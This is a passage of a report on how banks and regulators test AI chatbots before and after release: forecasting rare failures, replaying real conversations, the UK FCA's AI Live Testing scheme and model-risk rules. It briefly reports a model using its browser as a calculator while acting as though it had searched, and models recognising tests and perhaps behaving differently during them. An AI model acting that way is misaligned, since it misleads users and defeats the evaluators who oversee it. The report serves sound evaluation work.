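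The method has several weaknesses. The line depends on ten prompts, so an unusual sample can tilt it, and a small sample may not reach the range where the line is straight. If the bank's sample contained 16 wordings of each case, most of the ten could be versions of one question. Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast against billions of real messages. They also assumed that prompts after release come from the same population as the test prompts, so the method does not protect against new kinds of users, or against attackers who change their approach when it fails.

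Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of one fixed sentence, and accurately forecast the worst risk among prompts outside their sample. But they had randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, so most prompts outside the sample were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in it. Forecasting the risk for entirely new requests would be a harder test.

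### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can take its test prompts from real use. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed replaying old conversations with a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the idea covering about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The team took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each would occur. After release, the team compared these forecasts with the rates in real use.

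When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In 13 of these cases, OpenAI also had a conventional test made of difficult prompts. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the conventional test in 7.

The replays did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. They were closer to the actual rate in only 11 of the 20 categories and no more accurate on average, partly because many of the rates barely changed. In eleven categories the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replays were closer in eight of those.

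The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A bank would face the same difficulty if its chatbot looked up live interest rates or account balances.

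Changes in use also matter. The typical category varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those periods. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations. Even recent conversations contain users' reactions to the old model, and no user responds to the new model's reply, so replaying them can't substitute for a user trial.

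A clean test cannot rule out very rare failures. If a failure never appeared in about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice one only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, which is one reason to keep monitoring a chatbot after launch.

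A bank launching its first chatbot has no conversations to replay, and outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, at least for a general chatbot.

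### When a model can recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify records of both. Their scores correspond to picking out the test from a random pair of one test and one real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the scores don't measure how often they consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that internal activity differed between test and real prompts in all six models it examined.

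A model's recognition that it is being tested biases the test only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. OpenAI reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

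In the worst case, a model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognised 90% of the bank's 960 prompts, only the other 96 would give evidence about its behaviour with customers, and the upper limit would rise from 0.31% to about 3.1%, even if all the responses were independent. If the bank added more prompts of the same kind, only the few that the model didn't recognise would help.

Replayed conversations reduce this problem because the prompts come from real users. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of that rate for real conversations.

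## Supervised live testing by the UK financial regulator

Since October 2025, some UK financial firms have been trying out AI systems on real customers with advice from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The scheme, AI Live Testing, has accepted 14 firms, including Barclays, NatWest and Monzo, for uses ranging from debt resolution to financial advice. There is still little public evidence on whether the tested systems help customers. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in early 2027.

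### Why the FCA set up the scheme

The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) cites a November 2024 survey of 118 firms, which found that three quarters already used AI, but mostly for internal work. At an event in January 2025, firms and others stressed the need to understand how existing rules apply to AI and to have a safe place to test it. The FCA had just told the prime minister that it would not write AI-specific rules, so it offered firms help with the existing ones.

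Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's data science unit, uses the term "POC paralysis" to describe firms building a proof of concept, or working trial version, and then never releasing it. Towers (2026) explains in *AI Live Testing* that the scheme is meant to get such products safely to market. The FCA also has a secondary objective to support economic growth, so it is helping firms to launch products as well as looking for faults in them. This makes its role different from that of an independent examiner.

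### The three phases

According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, published in January 2026, a firm needs a developed product that it plans to launch within months. It then goes through three phases with the FCA and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI:

1. **Discovery.** They discuss what the system is for, how it works, who is responsible for it and what could go wrong.
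2. **Framework validation.** The FCA and Advai assess the firm's plans for testing and monitoring, mainly by how well the plans address the risks from the first phase.
3. **System testing.** The firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The firm and the FCA then evaluate the findings together.

In the second phase, the FCA validates the test plan rather than the product. If a bank planned to judge its savings chatbot by customer satisfaction alone, the FCA could object before any customer used the chatbot, because satisfaction was a poor guide to people's choices in the FCA's own savings trial.

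In the third phase, the firm runs the tests itself, and the FCA may ask to see the monitoring data. Each cohort tests for about six months. The 2025 proposal required firms to demonstrate "effective" testing before they applied, but the 2026 terms require only that they have done "some". The difference may be only in wording, but early testing matters because the scheme exposes real customers to the product.

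### Why the FCA tests the whole system

Towers distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, which also includes the setting and its risks, human oversight, the evaluation methods, and the controls on inputs and outputs. The FCA tests the system because it thinks the risks and benefits of AI depend on the particular use.

The fund experiment with GPT-5 mini supports this view, since the same model helped or harmed investors depending on its instructions. Product design matters too. A bank that asks customers to enter their monthly payments on a web form doesn't have to worry that they'll forget to mention them.

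### Who has taken part

The FCA (2025) announced the first cohort in December 2025, and the FCA (2026) announced the second the following spring.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
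| Uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving | Support for investment decisions, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, identity and money-laundering checks |

The two cohorts have 15 places but 14 firms, because Scottish Widows is in both. The announcements do not show which firm is testing which use, so a Monzo customer, for example, cannot tell from them which of the bank's tools is in the scheme.

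The uses need different tests. A money-laundering check has a yes-or-no output that staff can investigate, although they may never learn about the cases it missed. Debt advice is harder to assess because its effects may take months to appear and a customer may misunderstand good advice. The FCA has not published separate test plans for the different kinds of use.

### What a test plan contains

The most detailed guide is a worked example in the 2025 proposal, about a lender that uses a predictive model to decide who gets a loan and to estimate the lender's losses. Although this is not a language model, most parts of the plan also apply to language models. The right-hand column below is an invented version of the plan for the savings chatbot.

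| Part of the plan | FCA's lending example | Savings chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Approval rates, interest rates and loan terms for different groups and regions; default rates | Share of customers advised to open the right account, including those who left out their monthly payments |
| Human checks | Staff review the model's decisions and can intervene | Advisers read a random sample of conversations |
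| Limits during the test | Fewer loans | Access for 5% of customers |
| Stopping | A "stop button" procedure for when problems emerge | Switch the chatbot off if it recommends a product that does not exist |
| Records | Reasons for individual decisions and a history of versions | Every conversation, with the versions of the model and system prompt |

The FCA offers the lending plan only as an illustration and leaves the hardest decisions to the firm, including the pass mark and the number of loans to test. It suggests measuring default rates during economic upturns and downturns, which a six-month test can't cover. It also suggests adding historical data, which would help, but a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

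A gap in approval rates between groups is also hard to interpret, because it could come from bias in the model or from differences in the applicants' finances. The paired applications described earlier separate these causes much better. A lender could test the model on those pairs before launch and then monitor approval rates afterwards.

Neither the proposal nor the terms of reference mention a comparison group, which is the most important omission for anyone who wants to know whether customers benefit. The FCA's own savings trial would have been hard to interpret without a comparison group.

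Adding a comparison group would take little extra work. If a bank already plans to limit access to 5% of customers, it can choose them at random and compare them with a random sample of the rest. Measuring the outcome would be harder because real customers' cases, unlike vignettes, have no predetermined right answer. Advisers would have to review the finances of each customer in both groups without knowing who had used the chatbot.

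### Concerns about the proposal

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal and summarised them in *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025). Only 15 came from regulated firms. The other 52 included responses from consultancies, technology companies and AI testing specialists such as Advai, so the strong support for more testing isn't surprising.

Almost all the respondents pointed out that AI systems can give different results for the same input and it is hard to know how much testing is enough. Some asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or a firm needed 95%, and whether a model should match human staff or beat them. The answer depends on the product. A chatbot that led 90% of savers to the right account would be much better than the FCA's web page, but a system that sent 5% of payments to the wrong person would be useless.

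Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can hold a named manager responsible for a breach if the manager did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. A few respondents wrote that managers don't know what counts as reasonable for AI and so hesitate to approve it. Respondents also worried about models from outside suppliers, who may not disclose known biases or error rates and may update a model without the customer noticing. Some reported that firms were using only their own models for this reason.

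A few respondents doubted that firms can adequately test the most capable models, since a model may behave differently in use than in validation. Live testing addresses part of this problem because the customers are real. It helps much less with rare but serious failures, which respondents also worried about, because a six-month test with limited access may not include one.

### Monitoring after launch

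In July 2026, the FCA published the Mills Review, a report by its executive director Sheldon Mills on how AI could change personal finance by 2030. It recommends a larger role for the FCA's AI Lab, which runs the live testing. According to *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, the review calls for a shift from checking a model once at launch to monitoring it in use. One reason is that models may give different answers to similar questions, which makes it hard for a firm to treat customers consistently.

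Monitoring by hand is slow to detect a change. Suppose advisers read 200 randomly chosen conversations a week, and the chatbot gives wrong advice in 2% of them, or about four a week. The supplier then updates the model and the error rate doubles. The advisers now find about eight errors a week, but at the old rate they would still have found eight or more in about one week in 20 by chance. Over four weeks they would expect to find 32 errors instead of 16, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. By then, if 10,000 customers use the chatbot each week, about 800 more of them will have received wrong advice because of the update.

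The bank could find out sooner by running a fixed set of test questions whenever the model changes, and every night in case the supplier doesn't announce a change. The fixed set would miss new kinds of question, so the bank would still need advisers to read real conversations.

The Mills Review also questions whether human approval of an AI's output is a safeguard in itself. Freshfields reports that reviewers need the right information and the ability to challenge what they see. An adviser who sees only "recommended: fixed-term account" has no reason to object, but might notice from the whole conversation that nobody asked how the saver would pay in her money. The review suggests that firms decide which actions need approval based on their risk and whether the firm can reverse them.

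### What the FCA has published so far

The FCA first planned to publish its evaluation in spring 2026, then towards the end of that year, and now plans to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation had not been published by early December 2026. The delay is partly due to the second cohort, whose testing runs until the end of 2026.

Under the proposal, the evaluation may measure the number of firms that apply and complete tests, the types of model, their uses, their likely effect on the market, and evidence of good outcomes for consumers and markets. Only the last of these would show whether consumers were better off.

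The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from 19 October, already includes some lessons from the scheme. It also draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and its other work with them. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the collection's main subjects as the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep working when something breaks. The FCA also warned in the guidance about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). The examples of good and poor practice can help a bank plan its tests, but they can't replace an evaluation of how the tested systems performed.

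The Mills Review did not change any rules. Its most relevant recommendation for the public was that the FCA begin examining the use of general chatbots for personal finance within three to six months, a period that ends in early January 2027. LawFuel reports that the FCA confirmed, in a speech published with the October guidance, that it was working the review's recommendations into its current projects. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer AI agents for financial tasks. According to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, one of the FCA's demands is that firms communicate openly with customers.

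### What participation establishes

A place in the scheme means that an FCA panel considered a firm's product relevant and ready enough for a live test, not that the product passed one. The terms of reference exclude auditing and technical certification, and the firm remains responsible for what happens to its customers. The FCA can, however, give a participant individual guidance or waive or modify a rule for it.

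Participation is also voluntary and competitive. The FCA chooses firms that have already identified their risks and done some testing, and these are probably better prepared than the average firm. Even excellent results from all 14 would therefore be weak evidence about companies that never applied. Each firm's place covers one particular use, and the firm must talk to the FCA if that use changes materially.

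More than a quarter of UK consumers trust general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial guidance, according to research cited in Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. These services mostly fall outside financial regulation and lack the protections that come with regulated advice. Companies that supply AI models to the financial sector may apply to AI Live Testing, but none of the 14 participants runs a general chatbot, so people who rely on one for guidance do not benefit from the tests.

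### Programmes in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in 2025, paired organisations that had built applications on generative AI with specialist testing firms. An outside tester is less likely than the developer to overlook an embarrassing fault, although in the FCA's scheme Advai can at least challenge the firm's plans. The pilot's main published results are lessons about testing and don't measure whether users were better off. Participants found that they often had to create realistic test data themselves, sometimes needed to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and needed people to check judge models.

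Besides the model tests and field tests mentioned at the start of this report, NIST's ARIA programme includes red teaming, in which testers try to make the application misbehave. The combination is useful because a red teamer can find a failure that hardly any customer would cause, and the field test gives some idea of how common it is. NIST's pilot used everyday tasks such as planning meals, so its results would be a weak guide to financial advice. The FCA's scheme is more realistic because its customers have their own money at stake.

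### What model risk rules ask of a bank

Banks also have to manage model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. The statement applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It expects them to list all their models, rank them by importance and complexity, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor their performance. These expectations also apply to models bought from suppliers. The definition of a model in SS1/23 allows for written output, so it can cover a savings chatbot.

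In the US, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance in 2011, known as SR 11-7, that shaped how American banks test their models. It describes validation as a check of the model's design, continued monitoring, and a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes. It also recommends checking whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the outputs, which for a language model amounts to a prompt sensitivity test. The guidance predates today's chatbots, so a US bank should check its regulators' latest position, including whether it covers generative AI.

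Neither document sets a minimum accuracy for chatbots, a number of rewordings to test or a requirement to run a trial with customers. A UK bank must also follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers receive them. For a savings chatbot, this duty is probably the stronger reason to run a user trial.
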